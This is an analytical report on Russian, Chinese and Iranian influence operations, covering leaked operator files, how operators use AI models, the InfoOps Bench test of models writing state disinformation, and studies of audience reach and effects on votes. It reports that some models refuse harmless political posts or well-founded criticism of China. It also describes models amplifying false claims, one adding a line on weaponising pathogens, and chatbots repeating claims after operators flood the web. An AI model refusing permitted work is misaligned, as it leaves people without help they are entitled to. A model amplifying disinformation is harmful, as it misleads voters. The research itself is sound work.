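The chats show Dougan quarrelling with his superiors and growing disappointed with Russia. When the Russian authorities began officially blocking Telegram in March 2026, he wrote that he was almost ready to call on citizens to rise up against censorship. Korovin replied that it was not worth moving to Russia just to end up in prison. Dougan also complained about his earnings and threatened to leave for Belarus. According to Lyndell, security officials had grown tired of Dougan, but he was still trying to sell them his services.

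A sponsor can therefore control an operation without having much control over the operator. Dougan had the GRU's servers and stories, and from outside he looked like a trusted asset, but he was also a freelancer who argued about pay and fell out with colleagues. When such a network goes quiet, the reason may be a takedown, a change of policy in Moscow or an internal dispute.

**Work for China.** *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy*, an article in the Czech magazine Voxpot based on the leaked files, reports that since February 2026 Dougan had been running GNEWS.cz, a site owned by a Czech China specialist, and four related sites. He moved them to new servers, built an app, set up automatic translation into eight languages and monitored their traffic. According to the messages, China paid for the work. GNEWS.cz republished articles from China Media Group, the state broadcaster, in Czech, and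 China's embassy in Prague spent thousands of dollars on banner adverts there.

An outside investigator might have traced these sites to Dougan and, knowing who he was, attributed them to Russian military intelligence. The technical work would have been sound, but the conclusion about the sponsor would apparently have been wrong. Technical staff who work for several clients show the same habits, and sometimes use the same servers, in each job. The evidence for Chinese funding comes from private messages, but buying adverts is an open transaction and might not give the buyer full control of what a site publishes.

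### The Social Design Agency files

Dougan's network appeared to have more staff than it did, while Doppelganger had a large organisation behind pages that few people read. Internal files from the Social Design Agency have leaked more than once. The US government drew on the agency's planning papers when it seized domains in September 2024, and the same month a group of European newsrooms published findings from a large set of the agency's internal files. Hacked correspondence between the agency's staff and the Russian presidential administration followed in October 2026.

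Lyndell's *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (2026) uses the correspondence to describe the organisation. The presidential administration set it up in 2022 under Sergei Kiriyenko and Ilya Gambashidze, a public relations specialist, to spread Russian narratives "natively" in unfriendly countries. Its members called themselves "ideological troops" and "social architects". Hundreds of people took part, including Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the Moscow institute that trains diplomats. They wrote fake news reports in several languages. Designers made deepfakes, and political strategists used AI to identify the issues each country's public was most sensitive about.

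#### Planning a fake

Operatives worked from assignments. In early June 2024, before the Paris Olympics, one operative received a request for material that would discredit the Games and could carry planted stories. The message suggested guides on how to protect oneself from terrorism and infections. Such a guide needs no false claims, because it frightens people by appearing to be necessary.

Other material depended on events. After the first round of the French parliamentary elections on 30 June, a Russian Telegram channel showed a fire in Bobigny, near Paris, and blamed it on left-wing protesters. Somebody had spliced footage of the fire with footage of the demonstrations, and the local authorities had to explain that the fire had broken out earlier.

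The team also worked offline. In autumn 2023, Stars of David appeared on buildings in several districts of Paris. Lyndell reports that Russian agents had painted them and that the team's bots then spread the photographs. Someone who traced only the bots would have found accounts sharing real photographs of graffiti, as many alarmed Parisians were doing.

#### Recruiting Westerners

A separate hack exposed Reliable Recent News (RRN), the invented outlet that had stored Doppelganger's articles. The site held a catalogue of interviews with more than 500 people from over 50 countries, according to an investigation led by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and reported by Cristo (2026) in *Revealed*. The interviewees included legislators, former senior officers from NATO countries, academics, a French farmer and a writer on UFOs. One was a former British MP who argued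 that the West could not win in Ukraine.

OCCRP contacted more than 60 of the public figures in the catalogue. Most did not answer or said they could not remember who had arranged the interview. Some knew more than others about whom they were helping, and being listed does not show that a person took money or instructions. Many sincerely thought that Russia was a misunderstood partner. The operators only needed to find such people, and could choose from the thousands of Western "opinion leaders" they were monitoring.

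Like the influencers whom RT paid in 2024, the speakers were real and gave their own opinions, but the outlet was deceptive. Cristo also reports that the state-founded non-profit ANO Dialog coordinated invented outlets such as RRN, while the Social Design Agency did a broader range of work, including the clones. Outsiders had generally treated both organisations as Doppelganger. This was reasonable because they shared infrastructure and a sponsor, but it hid how they divided the work.

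#### Overstating results

The agency had to convince the presidential administration that it was worth paying. The files included a folder for this client titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It contained both social media posts that had repeated the agency's stories and articles debunking those stories. The staff had adopted the name Doppelgänger, which a Western research organisation had given them.

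Debunking articles were useful in client reports because they proved that somebody abroad had noticed the campaign. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University, who studied the earlier leak, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that the agency misled its own funders about its effect and that anxious Western coverage was the best help it got. The 2026 folder supports his argument. A newsroom that exposes a failing campaign may therefore help its operators keep their contract, but that is a poor reason to stay silent when voters are seeing the fakes.

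The agency's reported figures had the same weakness. In the files published in 2024, it claimed that its bots had posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, or about 280,000 a day. That total may impress a client, but it counts only what the bots posted and would be the same if nobody had read the comments.

The folder included Storm-1516's story about Zelensky's yachts, whose English version had appeared on Dougan's DCWeekly. Lyndell credits the story to Doppelganger. The operations spread one another's stories, so they may have cooperated on this one, or the agency may have counted a rival's success as its own. The folder isn't enough to tell which, because whoever compiled it had an interest in the answer.

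Lyndell judged that the team had more failures than successes. So an operation with poor results and clumsy pages may still have a large budget, and a small staff can run hundreds of sites. A bureaucracy that pays for volume and press cuttings will get both, and its staff have little reason to ask for better articles.

### What operators ask of AI models

Companies that run AI models see a different part of the work, because operators type requests into the companies' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish what they find. Most requests are for ordinary office tasks such as translating, rewording, drafting comments in a local's voice, and researching the target country. OpenAI caught Iranian users making requests like these before the midterms, and Anthropic cut off access for users who made them while writing for Russian state media.

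Some of the requests operators make to AI tools reveal far more about them than their posts do. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on a Chinese network it called Sneer Review, after its habit of leaving critical comments. The network's users had ChatGPT write the comments and an internal performance review that described step by step how they had set up and run the operation. The accounts' behaviour matched the review.

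OpenAI's February 2026 report described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The status reports described a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If they are accurate, this is another large organisation whose posts mostly drew little response. But like the Social Design Agency's reports, they were written for superiors and may be exaggerated in the same way.

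In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude both to write text and to decide whether each of more than 100 personas on X and Facebook should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. Because the service worked for several clients with different political aims, outsiders who grouped the accounts by behaviour would have found one network with no consistent politics, and might have concluded that it had no political purpose.

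Google's threat analysts wrote in February 2026 that influence operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were using its model Gemini to work faster. The analysts had not seen operators successfully automate whole campaigns or achieve a breakthrough in capability.

These reports leave out operators who host their own models, as Dougan reportedly did, so they over-represent operators who are less careful or prefer the best commercial models. The companies also choose which of the cases they caught to publish.

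### Faster, but better?

In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that language models would bring more operators into the field, let them work on a larger scale and make their messages more persuasive and harder to detect. In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy checked these predictions against documented operations, including CopyCop, Doppelganger, Spamouflage and Matryoshka. They found that AI had increased speed and scale but quality had stayed low, with poor grammar, garbled lettering in pictures and stiff video presenters. Sponsors had handed core jobs such as writing and inventing personas to AI tools, which blurred the difference between professionals and amateurs.

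Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also looked at GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked papers describe a system for profiling individual users and sending them tailored messages on a large scale. They had seen no convincing evidence of a campaign that worked this way. Like the Social Design Agency's documents, GoLaxy's papers were written to win clients, so they are better evidence of the company's ambitions than of its performance.

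The sample has an unavoidable bias because it includes only detected operations, and clumsy ones are easier to detect. If a few operators had used AI well enough to pass as real people, their work would be missing from the case studies. The finding is therefore solid for known operations but can't be extended to undetected ones.

Operators can also benefit from AI even when the articles it helps produce are of low quality. Morgan Wack and three Clemson colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, studied DCWeekly's articles from before and after the site began using AI in September 2023. In a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus, they report that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the change, and that readers in an experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

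Since November 2025 the evidence of improvement has been mixed. Spamouflage's cartoons and the pro-Russian accounts on X have become more polished, and Dougan's instruction to sound like a person was aimed at the weakness that Graphika described. But the man impersonated in the Talarico video found it crude, and an expert who commented on the Brown video said the same of that one. The tools have improved much faster than operators' care in using them. Most of these operators had little reason to take more care, since their clients measured their work by the number of posts.

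### How readily models help: InfoOps Bench

Whether an operator can use a commercial model depends partly on what the model refuses. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured this with claims that states were actually spreading. Its system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. A language model extracts the claims and scores each from 1 to 10 for the harm it would do if many people believed it. A second model with web access checks whether each claim is true. The benchmark tests models only on harmful claims that the second model did not judge true, and it takes 50 new ones each week so that developers cannot train a model on the answers.

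The researchers give each claim to 17 models using four types of prompt. The plainest asks for a social media post, and the most elaborate casts the model as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None of the prompts mentions disinformation or the claim's source. A full week produces 3,400 responses, which another model, Mistral Small 3.1, then classifies. Responses that keep the claim as it was (preserved) or make it more harmful (amplified) count as compliance, while refusals and responses that remove most of the harm (attenuated) do not. The integrity score is the share of responses that did not comply.

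| Model | Developer | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 66.6% |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 90.7% |

Mistral's models all complied more than 87% of the time, whatever their size, so size did not explain the differences. Newer models were not always stricter, as Claude Opus 5 complied in 13.2% of cases and its predecessor in about 3%. Models also differed in how often they amplified claims. The Ministral models amplified about two thirds of them, and one added its own line about turning deadly pathogens into weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in nearly half of the cases but never amplified a claim.

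The plain request worked best across the models, so an operator needs no special skill in writing prompts. People can run Mistral's small models on their own machines, and Icard and colleagues had already suspected that CopyCop used Mistral. If so, the operators chose one of the least resistant model families, perhaps because nobody could cut off their access.

Quelle and colleagues ran two further tests to find out why models refuse. In the first, which used harmless political claims, some of the high-scoring models avoided political posts in general, so part of their integrity score reflects a reluctance that would also frustrate an honest campaigner. In the second, which used well-founded claims critical of China, every Chinese model except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with comparable harmless claims, which suggests that refusals can protect a government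 as well as the public.

The scores have a margin of error, since the judging model disagreed with human judges on about one response in thirteen. The benchmark also includes material from open state media and diplomats, so many of its claims did not come from covert operations. It measures whether a model will write one post about a claim that someone else made up. The leaked files show that Dougan and the Social Design Agency got text written without trouble but struggled with money, colleagues, clients and finding readers.

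## How many people these campaigns reach and whether they change votes

A false story changes an election result only if real people see it, some of them believe it, and enough of the believers then vote differently or stay home. Fewer people remain at each step. Most published figures, like the ones operators send to their clients, are counts of posts or views, which give little indication of how many people believed a story or acted on it.

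### Posts, views, people and votes

The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign is probably the best-measured influence operation. The figures below are all from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which uses Twitter's counts of views and reactions.

| Measure | Figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 288 million in ten weeks around the election | One person can account for hundreds |
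| Americans who could have seen a post | About 32 million over eight months | Many probably never scrolled to it |
| Likes, reposts and replies | 1.4 million | Readers who did nothing are missing |
| Change in political attitudes | None detected | Covers one platform |
| Change in votes for Trump | 0.18 points down, with a range from 1.15 down to 0.78 up | Covers one platform, and the range is wide |

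To estimate how many people could have seen a post, the researchers multiplied the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter by 63%, the share of their survey sample with at least one of the agency's posts in their timeline.

Operators can also buy views, as Matryoshka did for its fake celebrity videos before the 2026 US midterms. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of these videos. According to InternetUA's *Російські кремлеботи почали кампанію перед виборами у США* (2026), the first posts on X drew 44,000 to 62,000 views each. On Bluesky, where the network was not yet buying engagement, similar posts got at most one like or save. The comparison is rough because Bluesky is much smaller and shows no view counts, but it suggests there was little real interest in the videos.

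Bought engagement often follows unnatural patterns. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (ISD, 2025) examined about 300 of Matryoshka's accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok. On X, one bot network made all its reposts of a post within the same minute, while another made exactly one a minute for hours. One TikTok post had nearly ten times as many likes as views. A TikTok account posing as a Euronews journalist reached almost 300,000 views, while another posing as a Reuters journalist got none, which suggests that the operators bought views for only some of their accounts. A patient seller can imitate a natural pattern, so engagement without these signs may still be bought.

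### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an operation has changed what people believe, so in 2020 Ben Nimmo, who also worked on Graphika's Peace Data report, proposed a scale based on what they can see. The Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, rates an operation by how far its messages travel beyond the accounts and communities where the operators first placed them.

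| Category | What happens to the messages |
|---|---|
| One | They stay in one community on one platform |
| Two | They spread to other communities on one platform, or appear on several platforms without spreading on any |
| Three | Real users spread them on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news outlets carry them |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify them |
| Six | They lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or call for violence |

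In August 2024 OpenAI placed Storm-2035, the Iranian network behind EvenPolitics, at the low end of Category Two. Spamouflage's Tibetan campaign also fits Category Two, because it used several platforms and almost nobody outside the network responded. The story about Zelensky's yachts reached at least Category Five when members of Congress repeated it. The Internet Research Agency's Florida rally fits Category Six, because it led real people to build a cage and put on a costume.

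The rally also shows the scale's limits. A few dozen people at a roadside can put an operation in the top category, while a story that a million people read on one platform stays in Category Two. The scale measures how far a message travelled, not how many people believed it. It also works better for single stories than for whole operations, because an operation may publish a hundred stories that don't spread and one that reaches a president. News coverage is hard to classify too, because an article that debunks a story also spreads it to a mainstream audience.

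### Matryoshka in the German state elections

Three German states held elections in September 2026, and Lower Saxony held local ones. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026), a study for the research centre CeMAS, documents 141 different Matryoshka videos about these elections between 30 June and 28 August, more than two a day. The videos made false claims about 53 politicians from five parties, including accusations of murder, fraud and addiction. Germany's domestic intelligence service warned that state and local politicians had become targets of foreign manipulation for the first time.

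*Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, Bernhard's (2026) investigation for CORRECTIV, found that the posts reached almost nobody, although the view counts on X suggested they had reached tens of thousands of people. Many of the fake reports were in English, despite carrying the logos of German broadcasters and newspapers, and some of the accompanying posts were in Spanish or Japanese, so few voters in Magdeburg would read them.

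The choice of languages makes more sense if the operators are mainly writing for the newsrooms they ask to check their fakes, including CORRECTIV's. Experts and the German interior ministry think the operators count on media and politicians to mention the fakes, and that the stories spread widely only when that happens. Bernhard's finding concerns the posts themselves, which had a much smaller audience than the news coverage of them.

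A year earlier, ISD similarly saw no notable response from real users, partly because platforms had begun deleting the posts quickly. X removed 73% of the sampled posts from the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky each removed more than 90%.

### How stories break out

Early in 2025, one Matryoshka video reached millions of people. It falsely claimed that USAID, the American aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. ISD collected 135 items from the operation in that period, and most failed to spread. This one spread because accounts outside the network, including Elon Musk's, reposted it. ISD's Joseph Bodnar told the Washington Post that one success in a hundred would be enough for the operators.

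A single success of this kind makes averages misleading. If 134 of the videos had 1,000 real viewers each and the last had five million, the last would account for 97% of the audience. A researcher who examined 20 of the 135 at random would have only a 15% chance of including it. Researchers who conclude that an operation reaches almost nobody can therefore be right about nearly every post but miss most of the audience.

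Storm-1516, the operation behind the Talarico videos, depends less on luck because it works through people who already have followers. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), an X account called Johnny Midnight, with more than 630,000 followers, has posted almost 60 of the operation's fabrications, more than any other account. Nobody has established who owns the account. X banned it after Bloomberg asked about it, then restored it a week later without comment. Meduza also reports that JD Vance, now the US vice-president, repeated one of the operation's stories.

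In these cases, the number of fake accounts mattered much less than whether someone with an audience liked the story. Depending on such a person also limits who hears it. People who follow a politician hostile to Ukraine mostly share that view already, so a story the politician spreads may strengthen their opinions more than it changes them.

### Whether exposing an operation enlarges it

ISD recommends that journalists and researchers report on Matryoshka only when it attracts real engagement, changes its tactics, or leaves patterns in large datasets that would help people detect it. ISD argues that frequent reports on an operation with few readers can make it seem more powerful, introduce its claims to new people, and weaken trust in information generally. Bernhard describes the same dilemma.

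Debunking a fake video that few people have seen can mislead more people than it corrects. Suppose 200 people see a fake video about a candidate and 20 believe it. A national broadcaster then debunks it for a million viewers, and one in a thousand later remembers only the accusation. The broadcaster has corrected at most 20 people and misled 1,000. If two million people had already seen the video and 200,000 believed it, the same broadcast would do far more good than harm. An editor therefore needs to know the real audience before deciding whether to debunk a video, but the public view count is the number that operators can most easily fake.

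Not reporting on these operations also has drawbacks. Platforms and domain companies act on published investigations, as the closure of CopyCop's French sites showed. Without coverage, search results also lack a reliable account of the claims. When the Talarico videos appeared, chatbots repeated the accusation before reliable outlets had written about it. A short fact-check that search engines can find would provide that account without putting the accusation in a headline. Articles can also describe an operation's methods, such as forged logos, without listing its claims.

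None of the studies above measured how many people learned of a Matryoshka story from its debunking. The operators seem to value the attention, since they keep seeking it, and the Social Design Agency put debunking articles in its client's folder.

### Exposure and votes in 2016

Eady and colleagues studied whether what people could see on Twitter was related to how they voted. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016, shortly before the election, and again afterwards, when it asked how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts in each person's timeline and looked for those from accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign influence operations.

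One per cent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian agency's accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. By the study's totals, those 15 people averaged roughly 140 of the agency's posts a day in their timelines. Most respondents had none in a typical week of the last month. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. Few of them followed the agency's accounts. By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposures came from reposts by ordinary users.

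During the last month, the average respondent's timeline contained four posts a day from the agency, 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more between the surveys. They asked about eight policies, including a border wall and tariffs on China, as well as general ideology and how far apart the candidates seemed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these. They also simulated how the respondents would have voted without any exposure. The median estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase, so the data are compatible with no effect.

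An effect at the upper end of that interval would still matter in a close race. If 0.78% of Twitter users had switched from Clinton to Trump, his lead among them would have grown by 1.56 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. About 21% of adults used Twitter, so a state's overall margin would have moved by about 0.33 points (2 × 0.78 × 0.21), assuming Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. Trump won Michigan by 0.23 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77. Even at the upper end, the effect could have changed the result in Michigan but not the presidency, since Clinton needed all three states.

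That calculation covers only Twitter. The agency drew far more reactions on Instagram and Facebook, and nobody has linked comparable data from those platforms to votes. The study also analysed only text, not images or videos. Its estimates rest largely on the few people with heavy exposure, who mostly supported Trump already and had little room to move towards him. Eady and colleagues note that the result might have been different if the posts had reached other people, and that data of this kind cannot prove cause and effect.

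An earlier study by Bail and colleagues (2020) also found no substantial effect on the attitudes of Twitter users who interacted with the agency's accounts. It covered only one month in late 2017, after Twitter had removed many of the accounts.

### Persuasiveness after a site adopted AI

Paid staff wrote the 2016 posts. On 20 September 2023, DCWeekly, an invented Washington outlet that Clemson University linked to John Mark Dougan, began using a language model to write its articles. To see what changed, Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November that year.

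After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. Wack and colleagues left out the two months just before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, with more about crime and guns. Leftover text shows that the model scored possible source articles for importance and rewrote them, so it probably helped to choose the topics.

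The researchers tested the persuasiveness of 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, on 880 American adults. Readers rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above that of people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible in both cases.

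The older articles were copied, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and RT, so the model had matched professional partisan writing. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, had found a similar result for articles written by OpenAI's GPT-3. About 24% of Americans agreed with a propaganda claim without reading an article, compared with 47% after reading the original and 44% after reading GPT-3's version.

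These experiments measure the effect on people who read a whole article and answer questions right away. If a thousand people read a site's article and it has the effect Goldstein and colleagues found, it persuades about 200 of them, at least for a few minutes. AI raised the number of articles, which gives the site more chances of being found, but nobody has shown that it raised the number of readers.

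### Answers from chatbots

Through chatbots, such articles may reach people who would never visit the site. Files that hackers took from Dougan's devices show that he hoped for this. In *Dougan-Leak*, Wannenmacher (2026) explains that an operator can either train his own model on chosen texts or fill the open web with articles that a commercial chatbot may find when it searches for an answer. The second method requires no access to the chatbot company's systems. In one chat, Dougan claimed to publish 43,000 articles a month, a figure nobody has verified. Wannenmacher found no proof that Dougan had changed the answers of any well-known chatbot.

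In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, tested how often chatbots pass on such material. The test concentrated on data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, it had not, so there was no mainstream report for a chatbot to find.

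| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about contested or false claims | 128 | 128 |
| Share that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, share that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, share that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

The 70% figure includes answers that named the Russian defence ministry as the source and warned that nobody else had confirmed the claim. Answers that presented a claim as fact made up about 20% of Claude's total and 34% of Mistral's. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral's model gave four different kinds of answer, from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to presenting the capture as fact.

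GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The list cut the number of answers in which those sites appeared from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Other pages may have carried the same claims. Mistral's model never read pages from TASS, RT or Sputnik during the test, but it was still more likely than Claude to present a claim as true. GDI compiles exclusion lists for advertisers, so it had a reason to hope the list would work better.

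Other tests have found lower rates. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of sites that republishes Russian state material in many languages, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. They concluded that the chatbots referred to these sites mostly because better sources were lacking on narrow questions, and found little evidence that operators were successfully "grooming" the models by flooding the web.

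The choice of questions explains much of the difference between 5% and 70%. GDI looked for weak spots and asked about them, so its result applies only to those subjects. GDI and Alyukov and colleagues largely agree about the cause but disagree about how far operators can exploit it. A newly invented scandal about a candidate is a data void from the moment it appears, and Storm-1516 invents scandals regularly. None of the tests measured how many voters ask such questions or whether the answers change anyone's mind.

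### Small effects, or effects that studies miss

One argument that these operations matter little is that voters see far more from parties, news outlets and friends than from any covert network, and even open campaigning changes few minds. Eady and colleagues cite research that found a shift of about 0.7 points from targeted Facebook adverts, and suggest that this might be an upper limit on the effect of the Russian posts. The most engaged readers of false political stories also tend to be committed already. Exaggerated warnings about these operations can lead people to think that foreigners chose their government.

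Election results alone are weak evidence of whether these operations change votes. Sandu's party kept its majority in Moldova despite millions of views for false stories about her, but it could still have lost votes because of them. In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD won decisively in September 2026, and it was not among the five parties whose politicians Meyer found under attack. But polls had put it well ahead since the previous autumn, months before Matryoshka's campaign began, so it could have won without the campaign's help.

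The opposing argument is that existing studies could miss local effects. A national survey of 1,496 people would include almost nobody from a single German district, where a few hundred votes can decide a seat and local newspapers may have no one to check a video. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes a local candidate, Eric Stehr, who had "mixed feelings" on first seeing fake videos about himself. If such videos discourage people from standing for office, measures of votes would not capture that harm. This argument still depends on the material reaching people in the district, though, and CORRECTIV found hardly any audience for the posts themselves.

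Effects could also build up slowly. People tend to find a claim truer after hearing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines whether AI could strengthen this effect by rewording a message so that it seems to come from many people. Experiments with a single article and surveys that end on polling day cannot detect such gradual change.

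Slow damage seems most plausible for trust in elections. After the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, social media users claimed fraud, but fact-checkers at Eurovision News Spotlight, a network of European public broadcasters, found no evidence of it. Later that month, fake videos claimed that postal ballots omitted the AfD or that officials were destroying its votes. Euronews' *Wahlen in Deutschland* (2026) compares the videos to Storm-1516's methods, and they closely resemble the fakes from before the 2025 federal election. People who see the same accusation at every election may come to believe that fraud is normal. But domestic politicians and ordinary users also make these claims, so a fall in trust alone would not show that a foreign operation had caused it.

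Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that an operation can succeed by provoking a reaction, even if its posts persuade nobody. Romania's annulled vote is the clearest example of a large reaction. The court acted on evidence of irregularities, without an estimate of how many votes the online campaign had changed, and there is still no such estimate. To make one, researchers would need platforms' records of who saw which posts, linked to surveys of the same people before and after the vote, in a place that an operation had targeted heavily. Platforms already have the viewing records, but the surveys would have to start before anyone knew which election to study.
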